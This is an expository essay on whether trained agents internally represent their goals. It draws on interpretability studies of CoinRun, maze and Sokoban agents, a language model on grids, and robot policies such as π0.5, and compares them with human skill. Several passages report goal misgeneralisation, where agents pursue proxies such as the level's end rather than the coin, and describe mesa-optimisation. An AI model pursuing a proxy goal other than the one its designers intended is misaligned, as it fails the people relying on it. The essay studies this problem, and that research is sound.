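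The theorem applies equally to a doorstop, an example Virgo and colleagues give themselves. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there. They agree that we shouldn't take this belief seriously. At the other extreme, they imagine a detective whose state changes in complicated ways with each clue. The beliefs attributed to her would reflect what she really knows. They don't yet have a way to measure where a given agent falls between the two.

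This is a legitimate way to save the claim that every good regulator has a model, but it makes the claim nearly useless for deciding what is inside an agent. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and they compare their approach to Dennett's. Like his remark about the chess program's queen, "the thermostat believes it is between 20 and 23 degrees" describes a real pattern without identifying a part that causes it. The goal comes even more clearly from the observer, who decides which situations are acceptable before the theorem can be applied.

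### Eight cups and three bits

The theorems about world models can't show that an agent represents its goal, because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues explain this by comparing three problems. Planning means working out a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out the goal from the policy and the environment. Their procedure is for working out the environment from the policy and the goal, so a researcher who uses it must already know the agent's goal.

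A much more elementary argument does apply to goals. Suppose that eight cups stand around a robot arm, which always starts from the same position, and that each cup requires a different first movement. An operator names one of the cups. The table, the cups and the arm are the same each time, so they can't determine which way the arm moves. Something else that affects the movement must differ, and it must be able to differ in at least eight ways. If all eight cups are equally likely, that amounts to three bits, since 2³ = 8. With *G* for the goal, *Z* for whatever state of the agent selects the movement, and *A* for the movement itself,

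*I*(*G*; *Z*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *A*) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The inequality holds because the movement can't carry more information about the goal than the state that selects it. An imperfect arm needs slightly less. If it moves towards the right cup 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the others, its state must carry at least 2.25 bits.

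If the operator always wants the same cup, the argument doesn't require the arm to carry any information about its goal. An arm built or trained to reach for that one cup can carry zero bits about its goal, as the endgame table does, and never miss. How much goal information a controller needs depends on how many different actions the same situation can call for as the goal changes. The grandmaster must carry some information about whether she needs a win or a draw, because the same position can call for different moves. A driver can brake for a wet curve without carrying any information about her destination, because she should brake wherever she is going.

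The agent doesn't have to keep the three bits in memory while the operator's instruction is still available as an input, because it can read the instruction again at every step. Once the arm has started to move, its position also carries information about the goal, since an arm halfway to the blue cup only has to keep going. But if the instruction disappears before the arm moves, the agent itself has to retain all three bits.

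Unlike Theorem 1, this argument needs no assumptions about probabilities, depth or how the environment works, and it seems hard to reject. Dreyfus could accept it, since he allowed that a network's response depends on its initial activity as well as its input. The argument shows that the controller must contain information about the goal that affects its actions, but a goal representation has to be more than that. The three bits might only select one of eight stored movements. "Movement five" would then carry perfect information about the operator's choice without representing the blue cup or any outcome.

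The two possibilities lead to different movements if someone moves the blue cup after the operator has named it. If the state merely selects movement five, the arm goes to where the cup used to be, but if the state specifies the blue cup as the thing to reach, the controller can combine it with the camera image and send the arm to the new place. In either case, the bits could be spread over thousands of units that also do other work, rather than sit in a distinct part of the network. The goal would then affect every movement but be hard to read or change separately.

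## Goals and plans found inside trained agents

A controller that must carry information about its goal might still use that information only to select a stored movement, and Dreyfus thought trained networks don't represent goals at all. To find out what trained networks contain, researchers have examined several that had no built-in planner and no designated place to store a goal. Most of these networks play simple games, where a researcher can see the whole board and compare it with the network's internal activity.

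### An agent that runs past the coin

We can't reliably infer from the scoring rule used in training which goal to look for inside a network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

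"Pursue" here describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is trying to maximise some reward, or it is just following some fixed policy. They applied the test in a small grid to a path that led to where the goal used to be, and found the path millions of times more probable under the first explanation. But the robot vacuum that drives to its dock's old location would pass the same test, although its list of directions doesn't represent the dock. The test identifies a pattern in behaviour, much as Dennett's remark about the chess program's queen does. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate any internal process of optimisation.

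The CoinRun agent also learned a value function, a running estimate of how well it was doing, which the training algorithm used to improve its policy. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot its value function rated highest. The policy's tendency to move right therefore matched neither the coin nor the value function's peak at the wall. In this agent, the learned sense of progress that Dreyfus described was a poor guide to what it would do next.

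Other agents learned different substitutes. One was trained in mazes with few keys, where it earned points for using them to open chests. In mazes with more keys than it could use, it went out of its way to collect them all. Another learned to reach a yellow line, but its training didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this choice in simpler mazes and noted that it counts as a mistake only if the designer meant the agent to seek the line.

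More varied training often removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when just 2 per cent of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin without such variety in its rewarded levels. It kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, but received no information about reward there. A fixed coin causes trouble because training can't separate a target that never varies from everything that always accompanies it.

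### The cheese in the maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to locate a goal inside a trained policy, studied one of these networks. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In others it headed for the corner, and occasionally it went to neither.

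Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would get the cheese, using three distances in the maze. The agent was more likely to get it when the cheese was close in a straight line, even allowing for the length of the path. This fits Dreyfus's idea that a situation draws a response from the agent, because seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the detour.

But some of the network's internal activity also tracked the cheese. Halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In eleven of these channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and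 in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They then raised just one of the 32,768 numbers, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place that corresponded to that number.

The researchers could not steer the agent to every location. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and editing all eleven channels helped only slightly. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

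The eleven channels carry information about where the cheese is, the network uses that information, and an experimenter can make it false. That is enough to say the network represents the cheese's location, but the evidence that it represents the *goal* is weaker. The network has no memory and receives the whole maze as input at every step, so it can't keep track of hidden cheese. The edits also change where the network represents the cheese, but not the agent's tendency to go to it. Mini and colleagues weakened that tendency by subtracting the difference that the cheese makes to the network's activity, but this often amounted to hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the same difference didn't strengthen the tendency. Nobody has found a part of this network that sets whether the agent's goal is the cheese or the corner.

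### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Going to visible cheese requires little foresight, but the puzzle game Sokoban requires more. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner leaves it stuck there and can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban about as well as agents with built-in planners. It has no model of the game and learns only from reward. It does better if it has to stand still for a few moves at the start, as we might expect if it used the time to plan. But it could instead be relying on complicated rules of thumb that benefit from extra processing.

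Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out to decide between these explanations. Their network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and its activity carries over from one move to the next. They guessed that the network might record, for each square, what will happen there later, such as the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square or the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either entry can also be "never".

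Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read these entries from the agent's activations at a single square. The probes predicted the agent's later behaviour far better than similar probes given the board, so they were not simply computing the answers from the position. Li and colleagues require this comparison before they call a representation learned. When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

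Probes also showed the routes forming. Making the agent stand still for its first five moves gave the network 15 extra passes, and the decoded routes came to match its later behaviour more closely. In some levels, a shorter but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when probes could first read its plans reliably.

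Bush and colleagues then edited the plans to see whether the network acts on them. To write an entry such as "never" onto a square, they added the weights that the probe uses to detect that entry, **w**, to the network's 32 numbers for the square, **g**:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way round. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The success rates, in per cent, were:

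| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors succeeded up to a third of the time, so almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes produce a detour. The probe's weights did much better in almost every case, though their advantage for boxes in layer 1 was modest. The researchers' edits marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

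These results are hard to fit with the view that networks store skill only as tendencies to respond to the present situation. The edit left the board unchanged, but the agent solved the puzzle differently because an internal state specified pushes it hadn't made yet. Dreyfus could reply that the network's ability to build such states is itself only a tendency, stored in its connections. That is true, but it is equally true of a program that searches for a stated target.

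### One box and two routes

Bush and colleagues thought that the network searched forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, but they based this mainly on watching plans form. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process in the connections of another network of the same type. They could read its plans without a probe. Some of its channels, which they call path channels, each represent pushes in one direction. A high number on a square in a "down" channel means that if a box is there, the agent will push it down.

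Suppose a box stands in the top-left square of an open four-by-four area, with its target in the bottom-right square and room for the agent to walk around the outside. The agent can push the box down three squares and then right three, or right three and then down three. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network as it played a level with the same kind of choice.

When the network first processes the board, connections that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of path. "Down" and "right" both become active on the box's square. Near the target, "right" becomes active on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it.

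With each pass, other connections extend these pieces by a square or so. "Down" spreads down the left-hand column from the box, while "right" spreads leftwards along the bottom row from the target, so this second piece grows backwards from the end of the path. Weaker connections let a path turn a corner by passing activity from one channel to another. The two pieces soon meet in the bottom-left square and complete a route. Another route forms in the same way along the top row and down the right-hand column.

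The agent can't push the box both ways, and on any one square, activity in the channel for one direction suppresses activity in the others. In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the connections slightly favoured "down", which broke the tie and shut off "right" on the box's square. Channels for the agent's own steps then respond to the chosen route, and the agent walks to the square above the box and pushes.

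Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the connections that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it. If a wall ran across the bottom row of our puzzle, this should weaken "down" on the box's square until "right" takes over. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this sort of pruning in a larger level, where a path growing back from the target ran into a dead end and the network switched to a different branch. When they forced the negative numbers near the wall to be positive, the network no longer gave up the dead end, and its plan went through the wall.

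The network also stores pushes that it can't use yet. When one box has to cross a square to the right and another has to cross it downwards later, the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has gone. An agent that only responded to the current board would have no use for the long-term channel.

When the researchers deleted what 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles that the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. They could also make the agent take a different move of their choice by editing path channels. They compared these edits with edits based on earlier probes:

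| What they edited | Success with path channels | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also weighted channels that merely accompany the plan. The difference is large enough to support this conclusion for the agent's movements. For boxes, the probes did nearly as well, so the conclusion seems too strong.

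### Where the goal comes in

A plan to push a box down and then right differs from the goal of getting it onto a target. A person could follow the plan without knowing what it was for, like someone following Cummins's directions to his house. To find the network's goal, we have to ask where the plan comes from and what we would need to change to get a plan for a different goal.

The network represents part of its goal fairly explicitly, since several channels mark where the targets are and it builds paths back from them. But we know of no separate state that represents that boxes *belong* on targets. That part of the goal seems to lie in the connections that start a path wherever there is a target, and we would probably have to change those connections to make the network push boxes into corners instead. The network therefore builds routes and drops the ones that fail, like the search program,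 but like the endgame table it has no stored description of success that we could overwrite.

Another part of the goal, keeping routes short, is harder to find in the network. The agent lost a tenth of a point for every move in training, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. But the numbers in the path channels don't reflect how long a route is. The network normally chooses a short route because its two ends meet sooner. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. In Cummins's terms, its preference for short routes is control-implicit, since it depends on the order in which things happen.

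Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also say they have located its learned value function. The evidence for internal search is strong, but much of the goal guiding that search remains spread through the network's connections.

Sokoban may also be unusually favourable to planning because some mistakes are permanent. A player can't pull a box out of a corner, whereas a tennis player can often recover from a poor shot. The network's layout helped too, since it had a set of numbers for each square from the start and could extend a path over several passes before every move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network with a different design, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in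 four more networks of the original type. Bush and colleagues still consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

Even in Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. Dreyfus was wrong to claim that trained networks in general store skill without representing their goals. He might still be right about networks whose every move can follow from what they currently sense, as Herbert's moves could.

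### A language model looking for the goal square

Unlike these game-playing networks, GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that went after useless keys, gets its goal from written instructions. Arghal and colleagues gave it a complete text map of each grid, with one symbol per square. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from open floors to mazes. The model wrote out some reasoning before each move.

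The researchers trained a probe to identify what was on each square of the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe correctly labelled between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled several nearby squares as the goal, so its precision was low. Its top prediction for the goal's location was, on average, less than two squares off, even in the largest grids. The probe identified walls much less accurately.

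This probe was more powerful than the ones used in Sokoban, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. On grids 11 squares across, it identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The prompt also states where everything is, so an equally powerful probe could perhaps have recovered the map from the text. If so, the map wouldn't count as learned under Li and colleagues' standard, even if the model has gathered the information in a new place.

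Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 per cent were the best possible moves on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the model sometimes fails because it represents the grid inaccurately, not because it is pursuing a different goal.

That is a reasonable explanation of some mistakes, but other figures count against relying on the decoded map. About 87 per cent of the model's moves were best on the real grid, so the real grid predicted them better than the map did. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, 61 per cent of the time on the largest grids and 87 per cent on the smallest. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by choosing a single goal location from a blurred map. More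 of the moves fitted when they allowed several candidate locations, but this also makes it easier for a move to fit by chance.

The accuracy of the map that one probe decoded fell from 75 per cent before the model reasoned to 60 per cent afterwards, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent (chance is 25 per cent). This may be because the model needs the map less once it has worked out what to do.

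To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues tried activation patching, which means copying activity from one run of a network into another. They made pairs of small grids that differed in where the goal or the agent was, so that the best moves were different, and copied activity between them. When they patched one layer at a time, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts, which included patches to the places where the probes had read the map and to the symbols for the grid itself.

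Copying every layer at once did change the move when the researchers did it at the grid symbols or just before the model's answer. But the first is close to giving the model a different grid, and the second is close to giving it a different decision, so neither shows much about how the goal guides the choice in between. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread across layers, so changing one layer isn't enough. The probes may also have found a copy of the goal's location that the model doesn't use. The original map stays in the prompt, and the model can use it again before each move.

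GPT-OSS-20B reaches goals in many different places, so information about the goal's location must affect its moves. Researchers can read roughly where the goal is from inside the model, but they haven't yet found a place where they can edit that information to change the route, as they could in the Sokoban network by editing a few squares in one layer.

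## Whether robot policies represent the task or replay a movement

GPT-OSS-20B only had to choose a direction on a grid, whereas a vision-language-action model has to control a robot arm. Researchers have tested whether an instruction makes these models represent the target or only triggers a practised movement, by moving objects and editing the models' internal activity.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

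π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, has two main parts. A vision-language model called PaliGemma, trained on images and text before it was ever connected to a robot, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements, and each of its 18 layers can draw on PaliGemma's activity.

The action expert generates 50 actions at a time. Each action consists of seven numbers, which say how far to move the hand in three directions, how far to turn it about three axes, and what to do with the gripper. The expert starts from random numbers, **X**₀, and corrects them in ten steps:

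**X**ₙ₊₁ = **X**ₙ + ⅒ **v**(**X**ₙ, images, instruction)

Here **v** is the correction the expert calculates. After the tenth step, the arm carries out some or all of the actions, and the policy takes new images and starts again.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers train vision-language-action models to imitate recorded demonstrations. Unlike the Sokoban networks, these models get no reward for reaching the goal. They do well in training if they move as the demonstrator did, whether or not they represent the purpose of the movements.

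### Moving the basket five centimetres

Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. After further training on LIBERO demonstrations, π0.5 succeeds in 86 to 93 per cent of runs, depending on the group of tasks. But if the objects are always close to where they were in the demonstrations, a policy can score well by repeating the demonstrated movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a policy that reliably puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy dropped the soup off the table.

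Two benchmarks from 2025, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, had already shown how common this is. According to Grant and colleagues, slightly moving the objects in LIBERO-PRO reduced the success rates of two older policies, OpenVLA and π0, to zero. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. Even without deliberate changes, π0.5 failed all 25 runs of one LIBERO task from one range of starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 and 20 out of 25 runs from the neighbouring ranges.

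These failures count against any claim that the benchmark scores show a flexible understanding of the task. They don't show what went wrong inside the network, which might have selected the right object but got its location wrong.

### Injecting one task's activity into another

To test whether π0.5 represents the task or replays a movement, Grant and colleagues recorded its internal activity while it successfully did task A. They then gave it task B and, at every step, replaced the activity in the last two layers of its action expert with the recording from task A. They reasoned that the arm should respond to what the cameras now showed if the recording encoded the task, and follow its old path from task A if the recording encoded a movement.

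To score the result, they compared the direction of the arm's action with the directions of the actions recorded for A and B. Cosine similarity is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so they calculated

Δ = cos(action, A's action) − cos(action, B's action)

Suppose A's action points left and B's points forwards. If the arm moves 30 degrees away from A's direction and 60 degrees away from B's, Δ is 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37, which counts for A. They set aside near-ties, where Δ was between −0.05 and 0.05, and called A's share of the rest the override rate. For π0.5 it was 99.6 per cent, over 1,968 episodes. The results for five policies were:

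| Policy | Override rate, near-ties excluded | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The second column uses hand velocity for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, so part of their drop comes from the change of measure. Still, for every policy except π0.5 and SmolVLA, the finding clearly depends on the scoring. When Grant and colleagues injected random activity of the same size into π0.5, about half the episodes were still closer to A, so a rate near 50 per cent is weak evidence.

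SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent also averages two very different results. Injection into its action expert gave 78.6 per cent, while injection into its vision-language model gave 25.6 per cent and mostly made the arm stall. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. But they could overwrite only part of each layer's output because of how SmolVLA's code works, so information about the current scene could still get through.

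The method would have produced the π0.5 result whether or not the network represented the task. Information from the cameras affects the robot's movements through the layers of the action expert. Overwriting the last of those layers removes that information, and almost the only step left is converting activity into actions. Similarly, if someone recorded the signals from a tennis player's spinal cord to her arm and played them back a day later, her arm would swing at where the ball had been, even if her brain had represented the ball perfectly.

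An appendix to the paper confirms this. With the last two layers overwritten, the correction **v** no longer depends on the current images or on **X**, so the ten steps add the same total as they did during task A. The final action is then

A's action + (new random start − old random start)

When the researchers reused the old random start, the policy's output matched A's recorded action exactly. This also explains why the override rate stayed at 54 out of 54 episodes after a tenfold cut in the training data.

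Grant and colleagues count 1,614 of the simulated episodes on LIBERO's Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. These episodes also make it hard to tell whether a policy took on A's goal or replayed A's movement, because a policy looking for A's object would have followed much the same path in that scene.

A variation that is harder to dismiss mixed the recording with the live activity, so the current scene still had some influence. The arm followed A in 4 of 35 episodes with the recording at quarter strength, and in 34 of 35 at half strength. So the late activity strongly affects the arm. But the last layers before any controller's output are likely to hold something close to motor commands, and the experiment can't show what earlier layers represented.

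### The block that wasn't there

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a real arm, a UR10e. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 76.2 per cent of runs. When they injected the activity for stacking blocks while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm did the injected task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the others it departed from that task only after the gripper failed to grasp the toy. This time they reused the old random start.

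The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 runs with injected activity, the arm went to the old position. It closed its gripper on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there, and released at the recorded position. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

This is what a recording of motor commands should do. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, which is more informative. Grant and colleagues give no count for those runs, but they conclude that the fixed coordinates come from the injected activity. So, at least on this arm, the intact policy adjusted its reach to the object's position, which a list of stored movements could not have done.

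The best evidence that these policies depend too heavily on familiar positions therefore comes from tests like LIBERO-PRO, which move the objects and leave the policy intact. π0.5 does badly on that test, though not as badly as OpenVLA and π0, which failed completely.

### When the instruction matters

All five language-using policies retained information about the instruction, and a probe could classify the type of prompt with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Whether the policies used that information depended mostly on the scene. When π0.5 was given an empty prompt instead of its instructions, its success rate fell from 88 to 62 per cent on LIBERO's Spatial suite and from 90 to 6 per cent on the Goal suite. Each figure comes from 50 runs. A larger test with 500 runs gave 55 and 5.8 per cent for the empty prompt.

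In most suites, the scene is a good clue to the task because the policy has seen particular objects in particular demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of runs on the Object suite without an instruction. SmolVLA was the exception, failing all 500 attempts on the same suite.

A policy that acts without an instruction may still have a goal. According to the argument about the eight cups, a policy needs information about the goal only where the same scene can call for different actions. This is the case in the Goal suite, where success depends nearly entirely on the instruction. If the ten tasks are equally likely and π0.5 does the right one 92.6 per cent of the time, the state that selects its movements must carry at least about 2.7 bits of information about its task.

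Still, π0.5 uses instructions crudely. When told *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Changing only the object's name in the instruction did not reliably change where the hand ended up. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 needs an object's name to start a task but doesn't use the name to decide where to go. This may be true of single words, but it can't be true of whole instructions, which determine where the arm goes in the Goal suite.

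### Setting the goal from inside

The same paper contains a much better test of whether π0.5 represents its goal, though it gets less attention than the injections. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the vision-language model's activity at the positions of the filler words. In π0.5, they made the edit at layer 2, near the start of the network, so all later processing could still combine it with the camera images.

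To find the edit, they averaged the difference between the activity under the true instruction and under the filler, which gave a single direction, **u**. They added it to the activity at each position, **h**, in proportion to the size of that activity:

**h**′ = **h** + ρ‖**h**‖**u**

where ρ sets the strength. For the other policies, they used a separate difference at each position. The numbers of runs in which each policy completed the chosen task were:

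| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | SmolVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler only | 12/150 | 3/100 | 2/90 | 0/50 | 6/30 |
| True instruction | 139/150 | 91/100 | 86/90 | 46/50 | 30/30 |
| Filler with edit | 113/150 | 93/100 | 50/90 | 26/50 | 8/30 |
| Filler with random edit | 6/150 | 10/100 | 3/90 | 0/150 | 6/30 |

An edit taken from a different task almost never worked. So four of the five policies have a state that varies with the task, that the rest of the network uses, and that an experimenter can set separately. This state is much more like the thermostat's dial than anything researchers found in the cheese-seeking network.

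The edits have only restored goals that the policy could already achieve in that scene, and only when no other instruction competed with them. They might specify the bowl itself or the place where the bowl usually is. According to Grant and colleagues, Quanyi Li found that π0 links the names of objects to the places where demonstrators picked them up, which favours the second possibility for that older policy. An experimenter could test this in π0.5 by moving the bowl and then making the edit.

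### Steering speed, objects and success

Häon and colleagues changed what robot policies do by finding individual units associated with words such as "slow" or "up" and forcing groups of them to a fixed level. In a simulation with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups made the hand travel about 28 per cent further on average than the "slow" groups did. On a real arm running a version of π0, the "low" units produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" units produced the smallest predicted movements. To compare speeds fairly, the researchers calculated the slowed actions but had the arm carry out only the normal ones. The "high" and "fast" units made little difference.

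These edits show that the policies' internal activity has structure that can be used to change how an arm moves, including its speed and height. But an arm can carry a toy penguin to the same basket at different heights, so controlling the arm's height does not show whether the policy represents the basket.

The object that an arm picks up is closer to a goal. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 with sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Grant and colleagues report that such features could steer which object a real robot chose when the prompt was empty. They report a similar result from *Observing and Controlling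 Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, in which Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used simpler linear edits.

Swann and colleagues also found both features tied to particular training episodes and general features for movements and meanings. Further training on small datasets increased the memorised features, while larger datasets promoted general ones. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 paper that compares different kinds of robot policy, divides the general features into those that describe only the present, such as the fact that the gripper is lifting something, and those that carry information about what will happen later. A network would need something like the second kind to represent an outcome in advance, but a feature can predict the arm's next movements without representing what they are meant to achieve.

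Lei, Liu and colleagues (*RoboIRS*, October 2026) used steering to make π0.5 cope better with unfamiliar scenes. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs, and trained probes to distinguish the model's activity in successful runs from its activity in failed ones. They then shifted this activity along the direction a probe had learned. On 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects or changed backgrounds, the average success rate rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent.

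This suggests that the policy sometimes fails because it uses its abilities unreliably, rather than because it lacks them. But Lei and colleagues chose tasks on which π0.5 already succeeded between about 10 and 85 per cent of the time, and their method needs some successes to learn from. They also had to test whether pushing towards or away from "failure" helped for each task. So the direction can't simply represent "success", and nobody has shown that it represents anything about the goal.

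### Is a replayed movement a skill?

Policies that fail when an object moves slightly are bad examples of skill without a goal representation. Skilled control requires adjusting to changed circumstances, and a policy that drops the soup when the basket moves five centimetres didn't adjust, so over the range where it fails it has no skill to explain. Dreyfus's example of a trained agent that acts well without representing its goal is a tennis player, and she responds to the ball in front of her rather than repeating the swing she made yesterday.

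π0.5 has an internal state that sets which task it does, so policies like it are not good examples of agents that lack a goal representation. It still often fails when objects move, so representing the goal evidently isn't enough for skill. The policy also has to connect the goal to the current positions of objects, and this seems to be where it is weak.

Researchers disagree about which part of the policy causes the failure. Huang and colleagues, who saw π0.5 fail in the same way on real robots, blame changes in how it processes images after further training. Grant and colleagues blame the action expert, since their probes could still identify almost perfectly which instruction the policy had received. But a network can represent the instruction "put the soup in the basket" and still get the basket's location wrong, so Huang's explanation remains open.

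More varied training may fix this, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin, and Swann's results on larger datasets suggest the same. Grant and colleagues say it is unknown whether the reported abilities of π0.7, a newer policy from Physical Intelligence, come from recombining what it has learned or from memorising more movements. Researchers could test this by moving the objects and changing the instruction at the same time, without altering the network's activity.

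## What skilled people can and cannot report about their skill

Researchers could record and edit π0.5's internal activity, but much of the evidence about human skill comes from self-report, meaning what people say about their own goals, states or methods. Dreyfus relied on it when he argued that a tennis player can't represent the best position for her racket because she doesn't know what it is. People also reason in the other direction. They assume that if nothing in the player represents how she hits the ball, then how she does it must be hidden from her. Neither inference is valid, because all four combinations are possible:

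| | She can report it | She can't report it |
|---|---|---|
| **An inner state represents it** | A tennis player's plan to pass her opponent at the net | The angle of a slot, for the patient D.F. |
| **No inner state represents it** | A player's habit of returning second serves crosscourt, which she noticed on video | How springy muscles bring her arm back after a nudge |

The player's habit of hitting crosscourt may come from her grip and stance, in which case she didn't need an internal representation of it before she watched the video. She now has a belief about the habit and can report it accurately, but the belief doesn't produce the shots.

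The inference is more plausible if it is restricted to direct reports, which people make without observing themselves or working anything out, since a report has to get its content from somewhere. But a correct report isn't always a direct one. In *Chord skill*, 20 of 32 people who had practised pressing several keys at once knew exactly which combinations they had been practising. When the researchers asked how they knew, they said they had often reconstructed the combinations while writing them down. People who knew more about the combinations were not reliably faster at playing them.

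### D.F. and the slot

D.F. could post a card through a slot whose angle she couldn't describe. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that she also failed when researchers asked her to hold a card at the slot's angle without moving her arm towards it, so her problem wasn't a lack of words.

D.F. couldn't report the angle of the slot, but when she posted a card through it, her hand turned the right way, even though the researchers set the slot at random angles. So some state in her must have carried information about the angle, and her motor system must have used it. That state could also be wrong, in which case the card would hit the edge of the slot. The task doesn't test whether the state would persist if the slot were out of sight, but D.F. is still a good example of someone representing something she can't report.

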